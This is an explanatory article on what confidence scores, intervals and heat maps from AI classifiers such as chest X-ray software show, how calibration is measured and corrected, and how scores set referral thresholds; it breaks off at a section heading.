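# Confidence scores, intervals and heat maps as signs that an AI output can be trusted

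## What do confidence scores, intervals and heat maps say about an AI's output?

Many AI systems show a sign of how far a reader can rely on their output. The most common is a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 meant to be the probability that the output is correct. Many products show it as a percentage. Some systems give an interval, which is a range meant to contain the true value, or a short list of labels meant to include the true one. Systems that work on images often add a heat map, a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of the image led to the output. A radiologist, for example, can use these signs to decide whether to accept the software's finding, check it more closely or disregard it.

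Chest radiographs are a convenient example because at least one commercial product shows a score, an interval and an overlay on the same screen. The software that produces them is a classifier, a program that assigns an input to one or more categories.

### From a radiograph to a flag

Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department short of breath and has a frontal chest X-ray. AI software checks the image for several conditions, including pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall.

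The software receives the image as a grid of brightness values and first converts it to a standard form. *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers* (2021), for instance, crops each image to its central square, resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels and rescales the values to run from −1024 to 1024. The resulting grid of about 50,000 numbers goes into a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose constants engineers have fitted on labelled examples. *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* describes a version of the Korean product Lunit INSIGHT with 34 convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters over the grid and records how strongly each patch matches them.

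At the far end a typical classifier produces one raw number for each finding, called a logit. A logit can take any value. The higher it is, the more the network's arithmetic favours the finding. A formula called the sigmoid then squeezes the logit *z* into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 1.2 becomes 0.77 and −2 becomes 0.12. Chest X-ray classifiers usually treat each finding separately in this way, since a patient can have several at once. When the categories are mutually exclusive, designers instead use the softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The eye-scan system in *Developing and Evaluating an AI-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis System for Retinal Disease* uses a softmax to score the acute and chronic forms of one retinal disease. A language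 model also uses a softmax when it picks the next word or word fragment from its vocabulary.

Both formulas guarantee only that the score is between 0 and 1. If the scores are calibrated, findings with a score of 0.77, for example, are present 77% of the time. Only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether this is true.

The software then flags the finding if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, the share of images with the finding that the software flags, and lowers specificity, the share of images without the finding that it does not flag. The Lunit version above flags any score of 15% or more, a threshold that gave a sensitivity of 95% in internal tests. It therefore flags an image with a score of 20% even though, going by that score, the image is probably normal.

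Flagging images that score as low as 0.15 can be a sensible policy. Let *p* be the probability that an image contains a finding, *m* the harm from missing it and *a* the harm from a false alarm. Leaving the image unflagged causes an average harm of *p* × *m* and flagging it causes (1 − *p*) × *a*, so flagging does less harm once *p* exceeds *a* / (*a* + *m*). A threshold of 0.15 suits a hospital that thinks a miss is between five and six times as bad as a false alarm, provided the score really is a probability.

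A confidence score may not be a probability. *TorchXRayVision* (2021) presents an open library of chest X-ray models whose scores are rescaled so that 0.5 matches the estimated best threshold for each disease. If that threshold was a raw score of 0.2, a displayed 0.5 means the image is on the borderline, not necessarily that the chance of disease is one in two. Products also use different scales. Among the systems in *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening*, one runs from 0 to 100 with a recommended threshold of 15, and another from 0 to 1 with a threshold of 0.5. A radiologist who moves to a hospital with a different product therefore can't rely on their old sense of what counts as a high score.

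### What the radiologist sees beside the flag

Annalise Enterprise is an Australian product that checks chest X-rays for 124 findings. If the software can localise a finding, a purple overlay marks the relevant area of the image, according to the *Annalise Enterprise User Guide* (2024). A horizontal confidence bar shows the score, the threshold and what the manufacturer calls a 95% confidence interval. The *Annalise CXR Viewer User Training Materials* teach radiologists that confidence is high if the whole interval lies above the threshold, and lower if its lower end falls below. The product is now called Harrison.ai CXR, and its guide, *Introduction to CXR* (July 2026), still describes a confidence bar with the threshold drawn as a white line.

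According to the user guide, the interval on this bar is a fixed number that the software adds to or subtracts from the score, and it indicates the probability of a false positive. A fixed margin can hardly indicate that probability. With a threshold of 0.4 and a margin of 0.1, the interval lies entirely above the threshold exactly when the score exceeds 0.5. It therefore works as a second, stricter threshold and adds no information about the patient beyond the score.

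A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value of a quantity for one new case, with a stated probability. For example, a program that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray might print "9.5 to 11.5 years" with a stated probability of 90%. For categories, the equivalent is a prediction set, such as "pneumonia or pulmonary oedema", which is meant to include the true label with a stated probability.

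A confidence score estimates how likely the output is to be right, and a prediction interval or set gives a range or list that should contain the truth. A heat map indicates which parts of the input mattered. Only the score and the interval or set are statements about correctness. Once a CT scan has settled whether a patient had a pneumothorax, someone can compare the score with the result. The heat map provides no such prediction to compare, and even a map that perfectly reflects how the model works can accompany a wrong answer.

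Fan (2025), in *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI*, writes that explanations show why a model made a prediction but not how reliable it is, and that uncertainty estimates do the reverse. A reader can still use a heat map to judge whether a prediction is correct, but needs knowledge that the map doesn't contain. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, imagine a military analyst whose software has identified an enemy vehicle. The explanation shows that the classifier relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles, and concludes that the identification may be wrong. Without that knowledge, the analyst might have found the same explanation reassuring. In a second case, the camouflage is new and absent from the training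 data. An explanation alone could then mislead the analyst, but a good uncertainty estimate would indicate that the identification is unreliable.

Some products combine the confidence score with the heat map. In the version of Lunit INSIGHT in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, the position of the colour shows where the suspected lesion is, and the colour itself shows the confidence score, red for high and blue for low. Lunit's heat maps and those of the eye-scan system look much alike on screen but are produced differently. Lunit's engineers trained the network to produce its maps, partly with an error measure computed pixel by pixel, so each map is in effect a prediction of where the lesion is. The eye-scan system derives its map from the classifier's internal values, to show which regions contributed to the label.

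Scores and overlays can help a radiologist spot false alarms, but they don't help with missed findings when the software shows them only above a threshold. The Turkish product hChestXR, which *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* describes in routine hospital use, draws overlays only for positive findings. AI-Rad Companion, the product in *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, scores findings from 1 to 10 and hides those scored 5 or below. If such software misses a pneumothorax, the radiologist sees no low score or faint overlay that might prompt a second look.

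### A figure for the system and a figure for one output

Annalise's training slides also refer users to a separate performance specifications document, which lists the mean AUC for each finding. AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Like accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, it measures the system's performance across a whole test set, so the figure doesn't change from one patient to the next.

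People easily mistake a figure such as sensitivity for the chance that the output in front of them is right. An invented classifier, for example, flags 95% of pneumothoraces and wrongly flags 10% of the images without one. In a department where 20 of every 1,000 radiographs show a pneumothorax, it flags 19 of those 20 and 98 of the other 980, so only about 16% of its 117 flags are right. A doctor there who took "95%" as the chance that a flag was right would greatly overestimate it. In a unit where 200 of every 1,000 radiographs show one, the same classifier, with the same sensitivity and specificity, produces 190 right flags and 80 wrong ones, so about 70% are right.

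A confidence score is more specific to the individual case because the software computes it from this patient's image. But a score of 0.8 also has meaning only across many outputs. A single output is either right or wrong, and neither result refutes the score. Testing it requires gathering the outputs that scored about 0.8 and counting how many were right. The result can depend on which outputs are included. A score that is accurate across a whole hospital may be too high for images from its portable scanner and slightly too low for the rest.

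### Three tests

It helps to ask three things about any of these signs and to keep the answers apart.

Confidence scores and intervals can be checked against outcomes over many cases. Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the outputs are right, so that 80% of the outputs scored 0.8 are correct. For an interval or set, the measure is coverage, the share of cases in which it contains the truth. A heat map gives no probability to check against outcomes. The nearest equivalent is faithfulness, the degree to which the map reflects what the model's output depended on.

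Confidence scores can be right on average without showing which outputs are wrong. Imagine two systems that each get 800 of 1,000 cases right. One gives every case a score of 0.8, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a reader find the 200 errors. The other gives 0.9 to 800 cases, of which 720 are right, and 0.4 to the remaining 200, of which 80 are right. Its scores are just as well calibrated, but a reader who rechecks only the 200 low-scoring cases will come across 120 of the 200 errors.

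Whether people make better decisions with a confidence score or heat map depends on the reader as much as on the display. Tomsett and colleagues argue that where every decision carries high stakes, people must adjust their trust case by case, accepting right outputs and falling back on their own expertise when the system errs. People over-rely on the system when they accept a wrong output and under-rely on it when they reject a right one. A score that separates errors well doesn't help if the radiologist ignores it, or takes 20% for a clean result when the threshold is 15%. Even a crude overlay may help by drawing the eye to a neglected part of the image. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026), one radiologist says she rechecks the spot whenever the software flags something she had not seen.

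### Where the signs appear, and what EU law requires

Medical imaging has many such displays besides those in the chest X-ray and eye-scan systems. The fracture detector BoneView, for example, turns its score into words and line styles. A dashed box and the word "Doubt" mean 50 to 89% confidence, and a solid box and "Positive" mean 90% or more, according to *An overview of the performance of AI in fracture detection*. In the European Union, human oversight of such systems will come under Article 14 of the AI Act. The article covers high-risk systems, which also include software for sorting job applications and scoring credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Under the text on the Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that lets its overseers understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and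 stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article mentions "interpretation tools and methods" but doesn't require a score, interval or heat map. One legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticizes the Act for focusing on providers and doing too little about design and context as causes of that bias.

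None of this applies yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the same dates and cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that most diagnostic imaging software belongs to the product group because medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. The date for a chest X-ray classifier is therefore normally August 2028. A system already on the market by then must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities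 must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission may also limit particular requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where.

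## How is a confidence score computed, and when is it calibrated?

A classifier that has to pick one label out of several usually gets its confidence score from the softmax. If the network produces logits z_1 to z_K for K possible labels, the probability of label k is

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

The label with the largest probability becomes the output, and that probability becomes the confidence score. Suppose an eye-scan classifier with three labels produces the logits 4, 1 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each number by this total gives probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the classifier outputs the first label with a confidence score of 0.94.

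The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. Logits of 14, 11 and 10 give the same three probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, because adding 10 to each logit multiplies every term by the same factor. Since the probabilities always add up to 1, at least one of the three retinal labels gets a third or more, even if the image is not of a retina.

Training gives some reason to hope that confidence scores are real probabilities. Engineers usually train a classifier to minimise the log loss, which is the average of −ln p over the training examples, where p is the probability the network gave to the true label. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that with unlimited data, the model with the lowest possible loss would be perfectly calibrated. But real training sets are finite, and a large network can fit patterns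 that appear in them only by chance.

### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a classifier as perfectly calibrated if

P(output is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

This definition covers only the label the classifier chose, while a stricter one covers the whole list of probabilities. In the eye-scan example, the stricter definition also requires the second label to be correct in about 5% of the cases that get these three probabilities.

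Few outputs in a test set share exactly the same score, so evaluators sort them into bins of similar confidence. For each bin they compute the average confidence and the accuracy, meaning the share of outputs that are right. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points of a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

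For example, a model might produce 100 outputs, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. If 48 of the 60 are right, their accuracy is 0.8, and if 24 of the 40 are right, their accuracy is 0.6. A reliability diagram would show the 0.6 group on the diagonal and the 0.9 group 0.1 below it. As Guo and colleagues note, the diagram doesn't show how many outputs each point represents.

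The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each bin's gap by its share of the outputs:

ECE = sum over bins of (outputs in bin / all outputs) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. It measures the size of the average gap but not its direction. If all 60 high-scoring outputs had been right, the ECE would also be 0.06, but the classifier would be underconfident.

The Brier score needs no bins. It's the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. The 48 right outputs at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the 12 wrong ones 0.81 each, 10.2 in all. The 24 right outputs at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each and the 16 wrong ones 0.36 each, 9.6 in all. Dividing the total of 19.8 by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.198. (Many papers instead sum the squared differences over all the labels, which gives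 different figures.)

### Why the Brier score rewards honest reporting

Suppose a forecaster thinks that an output has a chance *q* of being right, and reports the number *r*. The Brier score they should expect is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term. The first term is zero only if *r* equals *q*, so the forecaster gets the lowest expected score by honestly reporting *q*. With a *q* of 0.7, for example, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 0.9 gives 0.25 and reporting 1 gives 0.30. This works because the difference is squared. If the penalty were the absolute difference between report and outcome, reporting 0.7 would give an expected penalty of 0.42 and reporting 1 only 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

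Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) point out in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* that ECE isn't proper, because a constant confidence score equal to the overall accuracy gets a perfect ECE. In the example, that confidence score is 0.72, since 72 of the 100 outputs are right.

| Scores attached to the same 100 outputs | ECE | Brier score |
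|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 outputs, 0.6 for 40 | 0.06 | 0.198 |
| 0.8 for 60 outputs, 0.6 for 40 | 0 | 0.192 |
| 0.72 for all 100 | 0 | 0.202 |

By ECE, the uninformative 0.72 beats the original scores. By the Brier score it is the worst of the three.

Something similar happens with real classifiers. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) tested methods for correcting scores on eight classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One method sorts the held-out scores for each class into bins with equal numbers of cases, then replaces each score with the frequency of that class in its bin. It lowered the ECE by 0.028 on average, almost as much as the most popular correction method did, but it also cut accuracy by 74 percentage points, a failure that the ECE alone would not have revealed.

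The Brier score has its own drawback because it mixes calibration with how informative the scores are. Of the 0.198 above, only 0.006 comes from the miscalibrated bin (0.6 × 0.1²). The other 0.192 would remain even with perfect calibration. One classifier can therefore have a lower Brier score than another just because it's more accurate. Berta and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the same classifier before and after a correction. A correction that uses only the classifier's probabilities can't add information about the image, so if the Brier score falls, calibration must have improved.

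### How the choice of bins changes ECE

If 28 of the 40 outputs with a confidence of 0.6 in the example are right, instead of 24, the classifier is underconfident by 0.1 on those outputs and overconfident by 0.1 on the higher-confidence ones. With ten bins, each 0.1 wide, the two groups fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.10. With two bins, split at 0.5, both groups fall into the same bin, which has an average confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.76, so the ECE is 0.02.

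When bins are wide, errors that cancel out within a bin are missing from the measured ECE, but making the bins too narrow adds error that isn't real. Suppose a calibrated classifier's scores all lie very close to 0.8, and an evaluator puts each output in its own bin. Four bins in five contain a right output, with a gap of 0.2, and the fifth contains a wrong one, with a gap of 0.8. The measured ECE is 0.32, although the true error is zero.

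This second bias is smaller for accurate classifiers, so using ECE to compare models that differ in accuracy can mislead. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against error rate for a family of image classifiers called BiT, after correcting their scores. The points lay close to a line, but the number of bins determined whether it sloped up or down, and so whether the more accurate models seemed better or worse calibrated. I am therefore wary of any ranking by ECE that hasn't been checked against the Brier score or the log loss.

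### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana that found neural networks well calibrated on two-class tasks. To see whether this still held, Guo's team measured the ECE, with 15 bins, of 19 combinations of network and dataset, 15 with images and four with text. Most had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network designed in 1998 had an ECE of 0.049. A 110-layer network was far more accurate but had an ECE of 0.165, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

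Their explanation starts from the log loss. Once a large network labels almost every training image correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence in those labels. During one phase of a training run, the network got better at choosing labels for test images, with its error rate falling from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities got worse, as measured by the log loss on the same images. Deeper and wider networks had higher ECEs, as did networks trained with a weaker penalty on large internal constants, though Guo and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation.

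The remedy they recommend, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same positive number *T*, the temperature, before the softmax. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes, and the logits 4, 1 and 0 give the top label a confidence of 0.94. At a temperature of 2 the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the top label's confidence falls to 0.74. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest, so the chosen label and the accuracy stay the same.

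To find the temperature, engineers run the network once on labelled cases not used in training and store the logits. They try different temperatures on these logits and keep the one with the lowest average log loss. Suppose there are ten such cases, all with the logits 4, 1 and 0, and that the first label is true in eight and the second in two. At a temperature of 1, the average loss is 0.67, mostly because of the two cases in which the true label got a probability of only 0.05. At 2, the loss is 0.61. It is lowest, at 0.59, near a temperature of 1.55, where the top label gets a probability of 0.82, close to the 80% of cases in which it is true. The engineers then use this temperature for all new cases.

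In Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling lowered the ECE in 18 of the 19 combinations. The exception was a news classifier that was already well calibrated, with an ECE below 0.01. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method, raised that network's ECE to 0.255. With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 constants to fit, and there were only 5,000 held-out images to fit them on.

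Clarté and colleagues instead choose the temperature that makes the average confidence on the held-out cases match the accuracy. On eight combinations of network and image collection, the two rules gave similar temperatures, all above 1, and similar results. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea of rescaling to a test of calibration that the statistician David Cox published in 1958.

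They also note that temperature scaling can fail if the held-out set is so small that the classifier makes no errors on it. The loss then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, which pushes every score towards 1. One safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1, but this also rules out correcting an underconfident classifier.

For a yes-or-no finding such as pneumothorax, temperature scaling also cannot change a score of 0.5, because that score corresponds to a logit of 0, which stays 0 at any temperature. If only 20% of images with that score show a pneumothorax, an older method, Platt scaling, can correct the score because it multiplies the logit by one constant and adds another. Adding −1.39 to a logit of 0 gives a score of 0.2.

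### What newer models and larger tests changed

Guo and colleagues' results suggested that networks would become less well calibrated as they became more accurate. Minderer and colleagues tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Several recent families, including Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the older networks. Within most families the larger models were slightly less well calibrated, but neither model size nor the amount of training data explained the differences between families. One BiT model, for example, had an ECE of about 0.018 after temperature scaling whether its initial training used 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters more.

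Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three newer classifiers were underconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for a Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively, leaving ConvNeXt slightly better calibrated. The study can't establish whether the underconfidence comes from the architecture, the training data or the training methods.

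Medical images gave different results. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the networks to breast ultrasound, children's chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. The two convolutional networks were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four image types. Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable corrections, but they helped much less on the ultrasound, X-ray and retinal images than on the skin photographs. A hospital can't assume that a model's calibration on everyday photographs carries over to its scans. A temperature fitted on one kind of image can make calibration worse when the images in use differ greatly from those used for fitting.

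Temperature scaling is no longer the best method available, but it is still hard to beat by much. Berta and colleagues compared dozens of correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, most of them on tables of data rather than images. For tasks with several classes, the best on average was a form of matrix scaling that penalises large constants more heavily when held-out cases are few. On 20 image tasks, it lowered the ECE by 0.089, compared with 0.086 for temperature scaling. It lowered the Brier score, summed over all labels, by 0.052, compared with 0.041. Flexible methods do overfit, as Guo and colleagues said, but a suitable penalty largely solves the problem. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this form of matrix scaling was too slow to run, and temperature scaling came third of ten. Correction barely helped a set of recent models for tabular data with several classes, where no method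 improved the Brier score by more than 0.0003 on average.

### Asking several networks

All these corrections start from the output of a single network. A deep ensemble instead averages the probabilities from several networks, often about five, trained on the same task from different random starting points. In an ensemble of two, if one network gives a label 0.99 and the other gives it 0.61, the ensemble's score is 0.80. An ensemble takes more computation than a single network because every network in it has to be trained and run.

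Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, and engineers normally stop using it after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they keep using it, run the same image through the network many times with different units switched off, and average the results.

Both methods also show how much the individual answers disagree, which a single softmax can't. Suppose two networks estimate the probability that a scan shows disease. If both say 0.5, the average is 0.5, and it is also 0.5 if one says 0 and the other says 1. The first case suggests that the image is ambiguous, and the second suggests a gap in what the networks have learned. Researchers call uncertainty from noise in the data aleatoric, and uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge epistemic. A sharper scan might resolve the first case,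 while more training examples might resolve the second.

Entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread, is a common way to measure the two kinds of uncertainty. For two labels, it runs from 0 bits, when one label has all the probability, to 1 bit, when each has half. The entropy of the networks' averaged probabilities counts as the total uncertainty, the average of their individual entropies as the noise, and the difference as the lack of knowledge (*Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition*, 2025). In the first case, the total is 1 bit and all of it is noise. In the second, the total is also 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is 0, so all of it is lack of knowledge.

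### Can noise and ignorance be told apart?

The formula always produces an estimate of noise and an estimate of ignorance, but these may not measure what their names suggest. Networks trained on the same data can share the same mistake. If all five members of an ensemble give a wrong label 0.6, they agree perfectly, and the formula counts all the uncertainty as noise. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that this is a general flaw. Shared errors make the estimate of noise too high and the estimate of ignorance too low. Network size may add to the problem. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites evidence that the estimate of ignorance can vanish as networks grow.

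A paper on language-model agents, also titled *Position* (2025), concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty, noise and ignorance, can't be separated exactly. It cites experiments in which estimates of noise recognised unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimates of ignorance, which are meant for that task. Estimates of ignorance also predicted disagreement among human labellers about as well as estimates of noise did.

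Part of this overlap may be real, since the noisy regions of the data can also be the ones a model knows least about. Measuring how much is real requires cases where the right answers are known. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) created such cases by taking the inputs of 13 real datasets and generating the values to be predicted, with known noise. They then computed how uncertain a model should be at each point and compared this with the estimates of 17 methods. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities put the cases in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

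The correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for noise and from 0.16 to 0.69 for lack of knowledge, depending on the method. When lack of knowledge meant the spread of answers that the data still allowed, its true value had a correlation of 0.42 with the true noise. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.36 in a deep ensemble and 0.50 in Monte Carlo dropout, so by this measure neither method mixed up the two kinds much more than their true correlation would explain. The result was less favourable when lack of knowledge also included the model's systematic error, which most methods largely missed. All of these tests involved predicting numbers, and Wizgall and colleagues leave classification to future work.

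Noisy labels also cause problems for calibration. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that temperature scaling and similar methods assume a single correct label for each case. Suppose three of five radiologists see pneumonia on each of many images, and the dataset records the majority view. A score of 1 for pneumonia would match every recorded label, even though two of the five radiologists disagree with each one.

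## Does a calibrated score tell right outputs from wrong ones?

If a score of 0.8 is calibrated, a radiologist knows that about one in five outputs with that score is wrong, but not which ones. To find them, she needs scores that tend to be lower for wrong outputs than for right ones. The usual measure of this use, called error detection, is the error-detection AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score that ranks every right output above every wrong one gets 1, and random scores get 0.5 on average. The AUC in a product's specifications is different, because it measures how well the product separates images with a finding from images without it.

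In the earlier example of 100 outputs, 48 of the 60 outputs scored 0.9 were right, as were 24 of the 40 scored 0.6. With 72 right outputs and 28 wrong ones, there are 2,016 ways to pair a right output with a wrong one. The right output has the higher score in 768 of these pairs, and the two tie in 960. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.62. If every output gets 0.72 instead, the ECE falls from 0.06 to 0, but every pair ties and the AUROC drops to 0.5. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.198 for the original scores and 0.202 for the uniform ones. Lowering the 0.9 scores to 0.8 also brings the ECE to 0, but leaves the AUROC at 0.62 because the order of the outputs stays the same.

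In real classifiers, too, better calibration does not always come with better error detection. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, describe one family of networks, DLA, in which the larger models had worse calibration (ECE) but better error detection (AUROC). In another family, XCiT, the reverse was true. On medical images, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that methods known to improve calibration did not necessarily improve error detection.

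The AUROC also has a limitation, because it does not measure how many errors a classifier makes. A weak classifier can get a high AUROC if its many errors are easy to spot. In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues compared seven methods for classifying ovarian tumours in ultrasound images. A deep ensemble had the best ECE, 0.027, but only the fourth-best AUROC, 0.747. The best AUROC, 0.798, came from a method that trains a varied set of networks together. That method also had the lowest F1, a measure of accuracy that combines sensitivity with the share of positive outputs that are right. The test set had only 278 patients, so some of these differences may be chance.

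### Setting a referral threshold

A hospital can accept an AI's output when its confidence score reaches a threshold and have a doctor read the other cases. To choose the threshold, evaluators sort labelled test cases by score and compute the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. Plotting these error rates gives a risk-coverage curve. "Coverage" here means the share of cases that the AI answers itself, whereas for intervals and prediction sets it means the share that contain the correct answer.

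With perfect ordering, a system that is right 72% of the time could keep 72% of the cases with no errors. With the scores in the 100-output example, it can keep 60% of the cases with an error rate of 20%, compared with 28% for all cases. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, split the gap between the real and the perfect curve into several parts. One part comes from poor ordering, and a better score can reduce it. Another comes from inherently ambiguous inputs, on which even the best possible classifier would sometimes be wrong.

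The doctors who read the referred cases make errors too. Suppose an AI gives calibrated scores to 1,000 cases: 0.95 to 500 of them, 0.85 to 200, 0.7 to 200 and 0.5 to 100. Suppose also that doctors would get 8%, 12%, 20% and 30% of the cases in these groups wrong, respectively, because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people.

| Cases referred to a doctor | Kept by the AI | AI errors | Doctors' errors | All errors |
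|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 165 (16.5%) | 0 | 165 |
| Scores below 0.6 | 900 | 115 (12.8%) | 30 | 145 |
| Scores below 0.8 | 700 | 55 (7.9%) | 70 | 125 |
| Scores below 0.9 | 500 | 25 (5.0%) | 94 | 119 |
| All | 0 | – | 134 | 134 |

A hospital that wants the AI to be wrong on at most 8% of the cases it keeps would set the threshold at 0.8 and would need doctors for 300 cases. A hospital whose doctors have time for only 100 cases would have to accept an AI error rate of 12.8%. A threshold of 0.9 gives the fewest errors by the AI and doctors combined, 15 fewer than referring every case. The AI's error rate alone can't be used to find this threshold, because it keeps falling as more cases are referred.

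Konuk and colleagues also found a best level of referral in real data. They took ultrasound examinations of 3,652 patients from 20 centres, each already assessed by about 14 doctors, and worked out what would have happened if doctors had read only the AI's uncertain cases. Every combination of AI and doctors beat both the AI alone and the doctors alone. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the combination raised F1 by about 4% over either, while using 75% less of the doctors' time. The best threshold differed greatly between methods, with one network doing best when it kept 95% of the cases and another when it kept 60%. Since the doctors had made their assessments without seeing the AI's output, the results don't show how they would react to it.

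*A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata* proposes a threshold of 0.80 for a classifier that sorts bone X-rays into normal, benign and malignant, with cases that score lower referred to a radiologist. The 15 most confident errors on malignant cases, five from each of three test runs, all scored 0.76 or less, so the threshold would have referred every malignant case the classifier missed in those runs. This is encouraging, but the threshold comes from errors already seen in the best-performing runs, and new data could contain a more confident miss. The amount of unnecessary review also depends on how many correct outputs score below 0.80.

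For a hospital choosing between two classifiers, accuracy can matter more than calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT models, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an expected calibration error 0.009 lower. They assumed a fixed cost for each referred case and a higher cost for each error. The more accurate model had the lower total cost at every referral rate up to 70%.

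### Does temperature scaling change the order of cases?

With two labels, temperature scaling can't change the order. If *d* is the amount by which the winning logit exceeds the other, the confidence score is

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

A case with a larger *d* has a higher score at any temperature *T*, so the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve stay the same.

With three or more labels, the score after temperature scaling also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels. In a four-label example from *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), image A has probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and image B has 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, so A has the higher confidence score. But at a temperature of 0.3, A's score rises to 0.59 and B's to 0.77. Lowering the temperature increases the ratio of the top label's probability to each of the others. B's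 score rises more because its top label starts out twice as probable as any other, while A's is only slightly more probable than its second.

The effect on real classifiers is usually small. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved the AUROC of most of their ImageNet classifiers. Rabanser and Papernot found that on CIFAR-100 it consistently lowered the ECE but hardly moved the curve. According to *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022), models whose AUROC improved did not necessarily get a better ECE, or vice versa.

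Some other corrections make error detection worse. Histogram binning replaces each score with the fraction of correct outputs in its bin. All the outputs in a bin then have the same score, so any useful order among them is lost. Rabanser and Papernot cite tests in which histogram binning consistently lowered the AUROC.

### Opposite errors in two groups

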